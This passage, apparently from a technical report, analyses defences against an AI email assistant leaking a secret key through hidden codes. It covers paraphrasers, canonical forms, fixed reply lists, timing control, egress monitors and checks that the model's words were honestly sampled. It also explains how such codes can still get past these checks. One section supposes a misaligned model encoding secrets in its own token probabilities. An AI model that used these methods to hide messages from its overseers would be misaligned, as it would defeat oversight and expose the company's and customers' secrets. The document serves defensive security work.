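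The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six codes completely, although most were crude. The aggressive one worked much better against codes in formatting and wording but had little effect on the two codes in the content. The choice between "employment" and "job" could also still leak information after aggressive paraphrasing. The receiver's accuracy of 38% was worse than guessing, so a receiver who knew about the paraphraser could reverse every answer and be right 62% of the time.

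Anwar and colleagues introduced these codes with explicit examples, and a code that arises on its own during training may be less regular and easier to disrupt. A loan summary also leaves the agent more room for judgment than some business emails do. The agent has few facts to choose from when it confirms a delivery date, but many when it answers a complaint. Reducing that room requires limiting what the agent may say, and a paraphraser can't do that without changing the content of the message.

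### A paraphraser that exposes hidden content

A paraphraser could expose a hidden message instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to keep track of coin flips in code, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to paraphrase the first model's reasoning. They rewarded the paraphraser for narrowing the steganographic gap, which is the difference between how much a text helps a reader who knows the code and how much it helps one who does not. They reduced the reward if the paraphrase changed the first model's answer.

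The resulting paraphraser produced text that was almost as useful to an outsider as to the model that had invented the code. Another paraphraser, trained only to preserve the answers, left most of the gap in usefulness between the two.

The email assistant's approver should see this kind of paraphrase, but the recipient should not, because it would reveal the secret in plain language. It would also be hard to produce. The training needed a reader who knew the code and a question with a known answer, and the company has neither when an unknown outsider holds the key. A properly encrypted message would look random to the paraphraser however long it trained. The method seems better suited to codes that a model develops by itself, when the developer has a copy of the model to test.

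### What rewriting costs

Paraphrasing did little harm to the mathematics answers in Roger and Greenblatt's test. After GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote GPT-4's answers, they kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own, so the paraphraser was not simply solving the problems again. On the general instructions, paraphrasing lowered the scores of both models' answers by 8%. At October 2023 prices and speeds, having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the time, which would hardly matter for 20 emails a day.

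Lost precision is a more serious problem. Anwar and colleagues had a language model compare 600 summaries with their rewritten versions. The mild paraphraser damaged the content of 3% of them and the aggressive one 16%. For example, "$11,457" became "more than $11,000", and annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount, a twelvefold error. Twelve years became a decade and a half, and a full-time job became a permanent one.

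The errors also biased decisions toward approval. In summaries that contained no code, aggressive paraphrasing blurred the high expenses and negative cash flows that justify a rejection. A model deciding from the paraphrased summaries correctly rejected 59% of bad applications, down from 67%, while its accuracy on good applications rose from 71% to 74%.

At a 16% error rate, about three of the assistant's 20 daily emails would reach the approver with errors. The mistakes are fluent and plausible, so the approver would have to compare each email with the original draft or the files to find them. The company could have the mail system stop the paraphraser from changing figures, dates and names, but then the agent's choice of which figures to include, and how precisely to state them, would also remain unchanged.

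The paraphraser also has to be trustworthy, because it now chooses the words. An attacker who controls it regains all the capacity that paraphrasing was supposed to remove, so running it on the same server as the agent would be a mistake. So would using a second copy of the agent's own model, which might recognize a hidden message and preserve it. A weaker model from another developer is safer, but Roger and Greenblatt point out that a weak paraphraser may be unable to replace an unusual example with a different one, or to tell whether two steps in a computer program can safely be swapped. It then has to leave the agent's choice as it is. They expect this difficulty to grow if the most capable models pull further ahead of the ones people can trust.

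A person could rewrite the messages instead, but they would have to reword 4,000 words a day, which is most of the work the company bought the assistant to avoid.

### Paraphrasing twenty emails a day

If paraphrasing limits the leak to 3 bits per kilobyte, a 1.2-kilobyte email leaks 3.6 bits, and a day's 20 emails leak 72 bits. Sending the whole key would take 72 emails, so the agent would finish on the fourth day. Without paraphrasing, at the illustrative rate of one bit per token, the leak would be 75 times faster and the key would fit in a single email.

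The same 72 bits would reveal a yes-or-no fact about 72 customers a day if both answers were equally likely. If the fact were a diagnosis that one customer in a hundred has, an efficient code could reveal it for nearly 900 customers a day.

An average of 3.6 bits per email does not guarantee that the key is safe for the first three days. A scheme would have the same average if it put the whole key into every email and the key survived paraphrasing in about one email out of 70. The receiver would have a one-in-four chance of getting the key on the first day. To rule this out, the company would need a limit on min-entropy leakage, which Roger and Greenblatt did not measure.

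For planning, 72 bits a day is a fair estimate of what simple schemes can get past a good paraphraser, but it cannot replace the specification's ceiling of 20 × log₂ N. With paraphrasing, N becomes the number of different emails that the paraphraser could produce and the approver would accept, and nobody has counted those either.

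## Limiting what the agent can choose

A company can decide in advance how many different emails the assistant is able to send, even though nobody can count the emails that an approver would accept. If that number is N, each email can leak at most log₂ N bits, whatever code the sender and receiver use. A smaller N makes the assistant less useful, so it makes sense to start by removing the choices that nobody would miss.

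### One way to write each thing

A canonical form is a single agreed way of writing something. If the mail system converts every draft to canonical form before the approver reads it, drafts that differ only in layout or notation become the same text, so the agent can no longer use those differences to encode information.

Invisible characters and lookalike letters should be removed first, because a short email can contain thousands of them. Removing them does almost no harm to English text, but it can damage text in other languages. Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters, although Metere regards them as having no legitimate use in an agent's text. Replacing Cyrillic letters with their Latin lookalikes would damage a Russian name. A company with customers in several languages therefore needs a separate rule for each language.

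Visible layout can also hide a lot of data. A 200-word email has 199 gaps between words, so a sender who puts either one or two spaces in each gap can hide 199 bits, most of the 256-bit key. Reducing every gap to one space closes this channel, and similar rules can standardize line breaks and repeated punctuation. These rules can spoil tables or code, but few replies to customers contain either.

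Many business emails also list details, such as an order number, an amount and a date. Seven details can be arranged in 7! = 5,040 ways, which carry 12.3 bits. An amount can be written as "$1,250", "$1250", "$1,250.00" or "1,250 dollars", which adds two bits. Fixing the order of the details and the number format removes both channels, but the assistant can then no longer put the most urgent detail first.

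Metere extends the idea to wording. One program replaces each synonym on its list with a preferred word, and likewise uses one preferred form for contractions and for active or passive sentences. If its list covered the ten synonym pairs in the earlier letter, it would remove all ten bits. But no list covers every way of rewording an English sentence, so N is still too large to count for free text in canonical form.

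### Choosing from a list

To get a value for N, the company can replace free text with a list of k prepared messages. The agent picks one, and its choice carries at most log₂ k bits. A list of 16 messages allows four bits, and doubling the number of messages adds only one more, so the list can be fairly long.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a similar limit, but its purpose is to keep an Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, from manipulating the people who read its answers. The paper's low-bandwidth Oracle can transmit only a limited amount of information. In *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an Oracle, this Oracle must choose its answers from a relatively short list. The paper's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. That design depends on the AI's objective, while a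 short list limits an Oracle with any objective.

Some recent agent designs also use short lists to keep planted instructions from reaching an agent. One model reads an untrusted web page and can pass only simple answers to another model, which acts on them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry. Its rules can let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer because the untrusted page then has at most one bit of influence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) also bans free text between the two models and limits how many answers can be sent together, since a long series of small answers could spell out an instruction. Limiting the type and number of answers in the same way also limits how much of a secret an agent can send out.

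Each type needs a tight definition. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) requires a minimum and a maximum for every number but sets no limits on dates. There are about 3.65 million dates between the years 1 and 9999, so an unrestricted date can carry 21.8 bits, while a date within the next 30 days carries only 4.9. Decimal numbers can carry more, even within a narrow range. The usual 64-bit format can represent 2^52 different values between 1 and 2, so five such numbers could hold the whole key. A price in the same range, rounded to the cent, has 101 possible values and carries 6.7 bits. Loose definitions may do little harm when the aim is to block planted instructions, which are hard to write as a date, but they make a leakage bound much weaker.

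Some questions can't be answered from a list, such as a request for a person's full name. For these, *Untrusted Content Masking* lets the model answer in free text if a person approves each answer. For the email assistant, this exception would undo most of the benefit of the list. A single free-text email can leak at most 4,485 bits, 11 times the maximum for 20 choices from a list of a million messages. An employee should therefore write any reply that isn't on the list, without seeing a draft by the agent.

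### Limits on number, length and timing

Halving the maximum length of a free-text email from 270 to 135 tokens halves the most it can leak, to about 2,242 bits. Halving the number of emails also halves the daily maximum. Both limits give customers shorter or fewer answers, and they do little to protect the key, which fits in 16 tokens of free text. They are much more useful when the agent has to choose each email from a list. If each choice can leak four bits, a limit of 20 emails a day keeps the daily total to 80 bits.

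Sending every reply at 5 p.m. closes the timing channel, which could otherwise carry 8.9 bits per email, but customers may have to wait most of a day. A faster option is to send each reply exactly two hours after the customer's message arrived, using the fixed reply if no approved draft is ready. Sending approved replies at the next full hour could still leak three bits per email, because an agent that can delay its drafts could choose among the eight hours of the working day.

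In Metere's tests, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while sending messages at a constant pace closed it. Metere's monitor can also add a random delay to each message, which has less overhead than a constant pace but only reduces the channel's capacity without closing it.

Some systems cannot wait for a fixed schedule. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) considers a computer with low-level clearance that sends messages to one holding secrets. The secure computer has to acknowledge each message so that the sender knows it arrived. But a hostile program on the secure computer can leak secrets by varying how quickly it acknowledges messages.

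Their solution, the NRL Pump, is named after the US Naval Research Laboratory and sits between the two computers. It stores incoming messages in a buffer and sends the acknowledgments itself, after random delays. The average delay follows the secure computer's recent speed, so the delays barely slow legitimate traffic. A hostile program can signal clearly only when the buffer is full, and it has to slow down to fill the buffer, which also lengthens the delays on its later signals. Kang and Moskowitz chose delays with no fixed maximum, because a program could otherwise send a clear signal by waiting longer than the maximum.

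They estimated that the Pump cuts the capacity to at most 1/n of what an ordinary connection allows, where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. A buffer for 100 messages would therefore remove at least 99% of the capacity. They based the estimate on an analysis of three strategies for a hostile program, and for one of them they offered a judgment instead of a full proof. By 2010, *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, by Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, described the Pump as a standard defense. Customers can usually wait a few hours for an email, so the company can use a fixed schedule and doesn't need to estimate how much capacity remains with random delays.

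### What official guidance allowed

The US Department of Defense published numerical limits for covert channels in its 1985 "Orange Book", a set of criteria for rating secure computers. In the section *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, the department called rates above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, since closing slow channels can make a system much slower for legitimate users. It also recommended that administrators be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

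A single email could contain the whole key, yet the email assistant would look safe by these standards. Its illustrative leak of 5,400 bits a day averages 0.06 bits per second, which is below even the audit threshold. The ceiling of 89,700 bits a day for approval alone averages 1.04 bits per second.

A 1993 guide to covert channels in *The Rainbow Books*, the US government's series of computer security manuals, concedes that no specific policy justifies the thresholds. It argues that the limit should depend on the secret. A channel of 10,000 bits per second may be harmless in a system that holds 10,000 satellite images, because an hour's leak would release less than 0.2% of them. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a 64-bit key in under 11 minutes. For a key used throughout an eight-hour session, the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that the key expires before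 all of it has leaked.

By the same reasoning, if the company replaces its 256-bit key every 90 days, the email assistant's leak has to stay below 2.8 bits a day, about 30,000 times lower than one bit per second. Auditing cannot make up for a higher rate because, according to the guide, a sender can encrypt the data before leaking it, so the audit records would not reveal what had leaked.

### The choices that remain

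Canonical form removes differences that mean nothing to the customer, but the agent may still have to choose between replies that mean different things. Suppose M replies are equally acceptable. The agent and the receiver can number them in advance, and the agent can then send the one whose number matches the next part of the secret. The approver has no reason to object to any of them, so the receiver learns log₂ M bits. For example, if a complaint could properly lead to a refund, a replacement, a discount or store credit, the choice carries two bits. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) states this as a theorem. However strictly the mail system controls the format, it can't prevent this leak while the agent is free to choose among the replies.

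A natural response is to ask the agent for several drafts and send one at random. But if every draft contains the same hidden message, the receiver gets it whichever one goes out. Requiring the drafts to differ helps only slightly. Suppose there are 1,024 acceptable replies and the mail system picks one of eight different drafts. The sender and receiver can divide the 1,024 replies into 128 groups of eight, with each group standing for a different hidden message. The agent submits all eight replies from one group, and the receiver can tell the group from any of them. The choice among 128 groups carries seven bits, compared with ten without the random pick. In general, picking at random from r different drafts leaves

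log₂ M − log₂ r = log₂ (M/r)

bits. For an email that could hide 270 bits, eight drafts remove three of them.

The leak falls to zero only when r equals M, meaning the mail system picks from every acceptable reply. Someone other than the agent has to supply the list of replies, because the agent could leave some out. The agent also must not be able to ask for another draw. If it could redraw until it got a reply it wanted, with a limit of 16 draws, it could regain up to four bits. Tailor's solution is to make the choice with public random numbers that the agent does not control, and to have a program check that the right ones were used.

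A fixed rule works as well as a random one. Lampson proposed one for the service that hides data in its bill. The service publishes its prices, and the customer, or an intermediary they trust, calculates the bill. Lampson called this "masking" and compared it to a purchase order, in which the buyer states the price and the seller can refuse. If the service can refuse after seeing the data, its choice to accept or refuse can still carry one bit, but it no longer has 1,024 amounts to choose from.

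Letting a rule decide can have little downside when nobody cares which option it picks. The 1993 guide describes a channel in the identification numbers that an operating system gives to programs. Programs could signal to each other at 10 to 500 bits per second by affecting which number came next. Assigning the numbers at random reduced this to a negligible rate with hardly any loss of speed. Choosing between a refund and a discount at random would also take little computation, but it would annoy customers, so a company would probably prefer a written policy.

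### An egress monitor for agents

Metere's egress monitor, which checks what an agent sends out, combines many of these measures. All outgoing text passes through a single checkpoint. In successive stages, the monitor puts the text into canonical form, looks for passwords and random-looking strings, rewrites the wording, and controls timing and volume. Each stage can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel a message. If an active stage crashes, the monitor cancels the message.

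The monitor also limits how many suspicious bits the agent can send to each destination. A base64 string of n characters uses 6n bits of the allowance, which refills at a set rate. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. A message hidden well in ordinary prose might not look suspicious enough for the monitor to count all its bits. If the agent chose each email from a list of k prepared messages, the company could make the count exact by counting log₂ k bits for every email.

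By default, the monitor blocks recognizable passwords and enforces only those other steps that leave the visible text unchanged. The remaining steps only record what they find, so a company can see how often they would interfere with honest messages before turning them on. Metere tested both settings by hiding random secrets with several methods and trying to recover them from the monitor's output.

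| Where the test hid the secret | Capacity removed by default | Capacity removed with every stage active |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, lookalike letters or text-direction marks | 100% | 100% |
| Order of data fields | 100% | 100% |
| Number of spaces or punctuation marks | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonyms | 0% | 100% |
| Base64 strings | 0% | 100% |

The average reduction was 60.2% by default and 100% with every benchmarked stage active. The default average poorly predicts how much would leak, because an attacker would use a method that still works. The 100% applies only to the methods Metere tested. They included choices of synonym, contraction and grammatical voice, for which the monitor has specific rules, but not choices of which facts to mention. The monitor can also have a language model rephrase each message, which should disrupt codes that nobody has listed, but Metere left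 this stage out of the benchmark because its output varies. If the rephrasing model is unavailable, the message goes out without rephrasing, so a company that relies on rephrasing for a bound would have to block the message instead.

The monitor's treatment of images worked in a test but still lets an image carry a large amount of hidden data. The monitor rounds each color value to one of 64 levels. In the test, this destroyed messages hidden in the lowest two bits without visibly changing the images. Metere acknowledges that an attacker could hide messages in the next bit instead. Even after rounding, there are 64^3,000,000 possible images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so one image can carry up to 18 million bits. To avoid damaging legitimate images, the monitor does not round those with a valid signature from an approved program.

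### Adding up the channels

Closing one channel is of little use if another stays open. Tailor's protocol, called CLBC, is designed for AI agents that may be colluding. A small program called a verifier admits a message only if it has the right format, follows the current policy, uses the required random numbers and fits the record of earlier messages. A cryptographic proof or similar evidence ties these checks together. Leaving out the conditions on what everyone already knows, Tailor's bound on the total leak is

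I(S; T) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ) + Σ (time + tool + token + environment),

where S is the secret, T is the full record of admitted messages and Zₜ is the permitted content of message t. The four terms in brackets are the bits that can still leak with that message through its timing, the agent's use of tools, the way text divides into tokens, and actions in the outside world.

This is useful because anyone who claims a total has to give a number for every channel left open. If the email assistant could choose its sending times, for example, the company would have to add 8.9 bits per email. But the theorem assumes that these numbers are correct, so someone still has to count the agent's options in each channel or close it.

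Tailor's tests are weaker evidence than the theorem because they measure how well particular decoding programs recover a hidden choice, and another decoder might do better. In the strictest tests, the decoders did no better than guessing. In a test with an attacker that searched for good codes, they beat guessing by at most five percentage points. However, the estimated leak in that test was as high as 2.585 bits (log₂ 6), which is the most that a free choice among six options can convey.

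Tests with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave less reassuring results. The decoders beat guessing by 35 percentage points on planning and negotiation but only two on summaries. Tailor attributes such differences to the number of acceptable options, which is consistent with the log₂ M floor. In a comparison of simpler defenses, the decoders beat guessing by 32 points with no restrictions and 24 points with paraphrasing, but did no better than guessing with a fixed format alone. This comparison therefore gives no evidence that the cryptographic proofs reduce the leak further. The fixed format also raised the share of tasks completed exactly from 63% to 83%, though it probably suits tasks with fixed fields better than customer emails. With a proof for every message, the typical delay was 27.5 seconds, which would be acceptable for 20 emails a day.

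### The email assistant as a form

Suppose the company replaces the assistant's free-text emails with a form. The mail system supplies the greeting, layout and sign-off, and copies the order number from the customer's message. The table compares two versions of this form. In the first, the agent fills in the remaining fields, and in the second, fixed rules fill in all but one of them.

| Field | Agent fills it in | Rules fill it in where possible |
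|---|---|---|
| Greeting, layout, sign-off and order number | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Main message, from a list of 16 | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Delivery date, within the next 30 days | 4.9 bits | 0 bits (from the order database) |
| Refund, from $0 to $100 in whole dollars | 6.7 bits | 0 bits (from the refund policy) |
| Apology, included or not | 1 bit | 0 bits (set for each main message) |
| Contact, one of four departments | 2 bits | 0 bits (set for each main message) |
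| Total per email | 18.6 bits | 4 bits |
| Total per day, including the fixed reply as an option | 371 bits | 82 bits |

The total for the agent-filled form is slightly too high, because some messages would not need every field. Even so, using a form does not guarantee safety, since at 18.6 bits per email the agent could send the whole key in 14 emails, in less than a day.

If rules fill in the other fields, the ceiling falls to 82 bits a day. Counting the fixed reply, there are 17 possible texts, so each email carries at most log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits, and leaking the key takes at least 63 emails, or just over three days. This limit holds only if the agent cannot change the order database or anything else the rules rely on. Otherwise it could choose the delivery date by editing the order.

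The form's limit of 82 bits a day is close to the 72 bits a day estimated for paraphrasing, but it protects the key much better because it applies to every scheme, while the paraphrasing estimate is only an average. After one day, the receiver's chance of guessing the key is at most about 1 in 2^174. The form protects facts about customers less well, since 82 bits can still reveal a yes-or-no fact about each of 82 customers.

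Human review also becomes more effective, because an approver can easily check whether one of 16 messages suits the customer. If only two would suit a typical customer and the approver reliably rejects the rest, the agent has three options, including the fixed reply. Choosing among them conveys 1.6 bits per email, or 32 bits a day, so sending the key would take until the ninth day.

The company could go further by having customers choose a subject from a menu and letting software select the reply. If the agent could then only send that reply or trigger the fixed one, it could leak one bit per email and the whole key in 13 days. This rate is still above the limit of 2.8 bits a day for a key that lasts 90 days, and the company would hardly need a language model for this job.

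A form with 16 messages will not answer every question, so some emails will have to go to an employee. If the fixed reply tells the customer that an employee will write to them, a referral looks the same as a rejected draft and adds no further option. The employee then has to read the files and write the answer without the assistant's help. If three of the 20 daily emails need this, the company gives up that help with 15% of its correspondence.

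## Checking that the model's words were sampled honestly

A form limits how much any sender can leak, but it also limits what the company can tell customers. A company that trusts its model and worries only about the server running it can keep free text and check whether each email is what the model should have written. Researchers call this check inference verification, because inference means running a trained model to produce output.

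### Re-running the model with the same seed

An attacker who controls the server can leave the model unchanged and replace its random token choices with choices that encode a message. Because the tokens can keep their usual frequencies, a checker who knows only the model's probabilities cannot reduce the leak below the entropy ceiling.

A checker who also knows the seed can do much better, because for a given model, input and seed there is only one correct token at each position. Rinberg and colleagues build their defense on this in three steps:

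1. A gateway outside the server logs every input, output and seed.
2. An isolated, trusted machine re-runs a random selection of the logged outputs.
3. The security team investigates tokens that the model would not have produced.

The trusted machine checks a finished text by feeding it through the model in one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position at once. It then uses these probabilities and the seed to work out which token should have been produced at each position. This is typically three to ten times faster than generating the text again. The machine also checks each token based on the text that actually came before it, so one early difference does not make the rest look wrong.

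If 1% of messages carry hidden data, checking 460 random messages has a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. That is enough to expose a thief who needs millions of messages. But the email assistant's 256-bit key fits in a single email, so the company would have to check all 20 emails each day before they go out.

### Why honest re-runs still differ

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Chips that run language models use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps more digits but has the same problem. The order of their additions depends on the type of chip and how many other requests they are handling.

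These errors change a token only when the random number falls very close to the border between two tokens. Suppose the model should write "arrive" for numbers below a border and "come" for numbers above it, and the random number is 0.62005. If one machine puts the border at 0.6200 and another puts it at 0.6201, the first writes "come" and the second writes "arrive". With almost any other random number, both machines would have chosen the same word.

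In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the checker used the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three candidates. The mismatch rate varies by model. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured mismatches in 0.40% of tokens for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.65% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even at 1.65%, about three quarters of the Qwen model's honest responses contain at least one mismatch.

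Rounding can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied. A checker that rejected every mismatch would reject most of the honest responses, so it has to accept either word when the choice is close. An attacker can encode data in those choices, but changing a word anywhere else produces a mismatch that rounding cannot explain.

### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues use a game to define successful theft. The attacker's sender and receiver first agree on a code. The sender then gets n random bits, which stand for the stolen data, and a random seed, and writes a response. A warden who knows the seed either flags the response or lets it through. The attacker wins if the response gets through and the receiver recovers all n bits. The receiver sees only the response in one version of the game, and also knows the seed in the other.

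A warden's rule may flag honest responses at no more than a stated rate, and it must keep the attacker's chance of winning close to that of a blind guess, which is 2^−n for an n-bit secret. Their Theorem 5.1 shows that if the warden would accept N different responses, the attacker's advantage over a blind guess is at most (N − 1)/2^n. For example, if the warden would accept 2^22 versions of an email, the receiver's chance of naming a 256-bit key after reading one is at most about 2^−234. This is the same limit as for min-entropy leakage, with the set of texts the warden would accept in place of the set the approver would accept.

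The game needs more than the email specification's conditions on logs, side channels and checking code. The attacker must not be able to predict or influence which messages the trusted machine will check. The trusted machine also holds the weights, so it must not become another route for leaks. Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking everything it sends except its decisions.

The attacker also must not choose the seed. A server that could try 1,024 seeds for each email could send a draft that happened to encode ten chosen bits, and every token would still match the logged seed. The paper's main list of assumptions lets outsiders choose the seeds in their queries, but an appendix says that the guarantees degrade sharply if an attacker can influence the randomness. The company should follow the appendix, have its mail system draw the seed, and allow only one draft per seed.

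### Scoring each token

The checker scores each token by its fixed-seed sampling likelihood, which is the probability that an honest run with the same seed would have produced it, allowing for rounding errors. In the software that Rinberg and colleagues tested, the model gives every token a number, the sampler adds a random amount determined by the seed, and the token with the highest total wins. Let Δ be the gap between the winner's total and that of the token the server actually sent. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues write the score as

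log Φ(−Δ / (σ√2)),

where σ is the assumed size of the rounding errors and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The winner has no gap and scores −0.69, the highest possible value. The checker accepts any token that scores at least τ, a threshold chosen by testing honest traffic.

If A_t(τ) is the set of tokens the checker would accept at position t, an attacker who avoids detection can send at most

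Σₜ log₂ |A_t(τ)|

bits. A position with only one acceptable token contributes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a 270-token email has five positions with two acceptable tokens and one with four, the total is 5 + 2 = 7 bits. The formula does not depend on the attacker's code.

The total depends heavily on how much rounding error the checker tolerates. With τ at −5, it accepts any token within 3.5 of the winner if σ is 1, but only those within 0.035 if σ is 0.01. In Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' data for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two leading tokens were within 0.05 of each other at about 2% of positions and within 2.3 at about 70%. A tolerant checker could therefore accept more than one token at most positions, while a strict one flags more honestly sampled tokens.

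Using the score alone also causes errors that no threshold can fix. For the same model, Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1% of honestly sampled tokens got the worst possible score. They therefore added a second test, which uses the model's ranking of the token before the random amounts are added. A token with a good score is "safe". A token with a bad score is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" otherwise. With a cutoff at the top eight, they count a suspicious token as log₂ 8 = 3 bits and a dangerous one as a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

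### What the test found

Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. They tested four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information that could get through to less than 0.5%, which would slow a thief down at least 200-fold. The check was slightly less effective with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

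Suppose a company's model weights take up 1 TB and its servers send out 1 TB of text a day. A thief who could use all of that text to smuggle out the weights would have them in about a day. Checking that the model's words were sampled honestly would extend this to more than 200 days, by which time the company may have caught the thief or replaced the model.

The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10^−2, or 1%, but its list of contributions puts it at 10^−2 percent, or 0.01%. The graphs show the rate in percent, so 0.01% is probably the intended figure. The email assistant writes 5,400 tokens a day, which would cause about one false alarm every two days at 0.01% and 54 a day at 1%.

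The 0.5% is also less reliable than the formula suggests, partly because it comes from ordinary prompts. An outsider can look for questions that produce many close choices, and Rinberg and colleagues say nobody yet knows how many the worst prompts would allow.

The count also assumes that suspicious tokens stay as rare as they are in honest text, and the paper leaves enforcement of this to each company. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried an attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B that carried an estimated 0.12 bits per token. The attack never produced a dangerous token, so a rule that flagged only dangerous tokens missed it.

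Finally, an attacker can leak information by choosing where to put a suspicious token. If the company allows one per email, the attacker has 270 positions and up to eight tokens for each. That gives up to 2,160 options, or about 11 bits, instead of the three bits the paper counts.

### When the receiver does not know the seed

Rinberg and colleagues prove two more limits for systems that control the randomness more tightly. Let p be the share of positions where the checker would accept more than one token, and q the number of tokens it would accept at each of those positions. In the examples below, p is 0.02 and q is 2.

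Theorem 5.3 requires the random number for each token to depend on the text so far and on a key the attacker does not have. The attacker also has time to try only a limited number of continuations, and so cannot search for a text with unusually many open positions. The leak is then at most

(p + δ) log₂ q

bits per token, where δ is a small allowance for luck. Ignoring δ, this gives 0.02 bits per token, or 5.4 bits per email.

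Theorem 5.2 adds a stricter condition, which is that the server must commit to each token before it receives the random number for the next. It should therefore give a lower limit. The printed formula is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1),

where h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. In the example this is 1 − 0.14 − 0 = 0.86 bits per token, 43 times higher than the limit from Theorem 5.3.

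The formula appears to be a mistake. It describes a channel in which 98% of symbols arrive wrong, and a receiver can learn a lot by reversing every symbol. The proof instead describes a channel in which 98% of symbols are random because the sender has no control over them. With two options, a random symbol is right half the time, so only 49% of symbols arrive wrong, and the capacity is 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token.

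For other values of p, the printed formula gives a limit that is too low. If half of the positions were open, the limit would be zero, even though a sender who controls half of the words can send some information. The March 2026 version still contains the error.

The corrected 0.0003 is not a safe limit either, because it assumes that the receiver finds both tokens equally likely at every position. If the receiver strongly expects one of them, seeing the other is more informative, and up to 0.01 bits per token could leak. The limit of 0.02 from Theorem 5.3 does not need this assumption, so it is the one to use.

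### Patient attackers

An attacker who changes only a few close choices in each message leaves little evidence in any one of them. Checking more messages gathers more evidence but also produces more false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. For every model, it raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest 250-response series. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token, 250 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B would contain about seven false alarms.

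Their own monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when a response contains a mismatch where the choice was not close, and it can fall when a response contains none. They use trusted runs to set the size of these changes, so that honest traffic does not raise the score on average. The monitor sounds an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts, model and machines stay like those in the trusted runs. Outsiders who write to the email assistant could break that condition by asking unusual questions.

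The monitor caught attackers who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. Attackers who knew the seed could restrict themselves to the closest choices. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every series of responses that leaked 0.026 bits per token. On the noisier Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none at 0.030 bits per token, even after 250 responses. In emails of 270 tokens, that attack would have leaked about 2,050 bits, enough for eight copies of the key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that limiting leaks to rates this low can slow the theft of weights but does not protect small secrets.

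Leaking a small secret can also put a model's weights at risk. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has copied an encrypted backup of the model needs only the key to decrypt it.

### A model that chooses to leak

The check cannot detect a leak that the model encodes in its own token probabilities. Suppose a misaligned model and the receiver share a code in which "arrive" means 0. To send a 0, the model can give "arrive" a probability of 99.9%. The server then samples honestly and almost certainly gets "arrive", and the trusted machine runs the same model on the same input and gets "arrive" too. Every token passes, so the check does not reduce the leak.

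Messages shaped by planted instructions also pass the check, as do messages from tampered weights if the trusted machine has the same copy. If an attacker changed only the server's copy, the trusted machine would often choose different words. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The check therefore covers two of the four kinds of sender in the email specification: the compromised server and, in some cases, the tampered model.

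### What the check adds for twenty emails a day

The table shows how much a compromised server could leak through the assistant's emails. The second row is based on 0.5% of the 16.6 bits that a freely chosen token can carry.

| Basis | Bits per token | Bits per email | Bits per day | Emails needed for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check, illustrative entropy | 1 | 270 | 5,400 | 1 |
| Rinberg and colleagues' 0.5% | 0.083 | 22 | 448 | 12 |
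| Attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B that the monitor missed | 0.030 | 8.2 | 164 | 32 |
| Theorem 5.3, with 2% of positions open | 0.02 | 5.4 | 108 | 48 |

The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an attacker who could otherwise send any tokens, including gibberish. Relative to an attacker who already has to write sensible email, at one bit per token, the slowdown is about 12-fold, and the key still leaks within a day. The weights were never in danger from this assistant, because 20 emails a day could carry at most 89,700 bits, whatever their text, and sending 1 TB at that rate would take over 240,000 years.

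A company with so little email can use a stricter check. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* that a server can avoid the differences between runs by not grouping requests together, but that this makes it much slower. The slowdown would be expensive for a busy provider but hardly matters for 20 emails. If the server and the trusted machine also use the same hardware and software, the company can require every token to match. It could even generate the emails on the trusted machine instead, so that a compromised server couldn't alter them.

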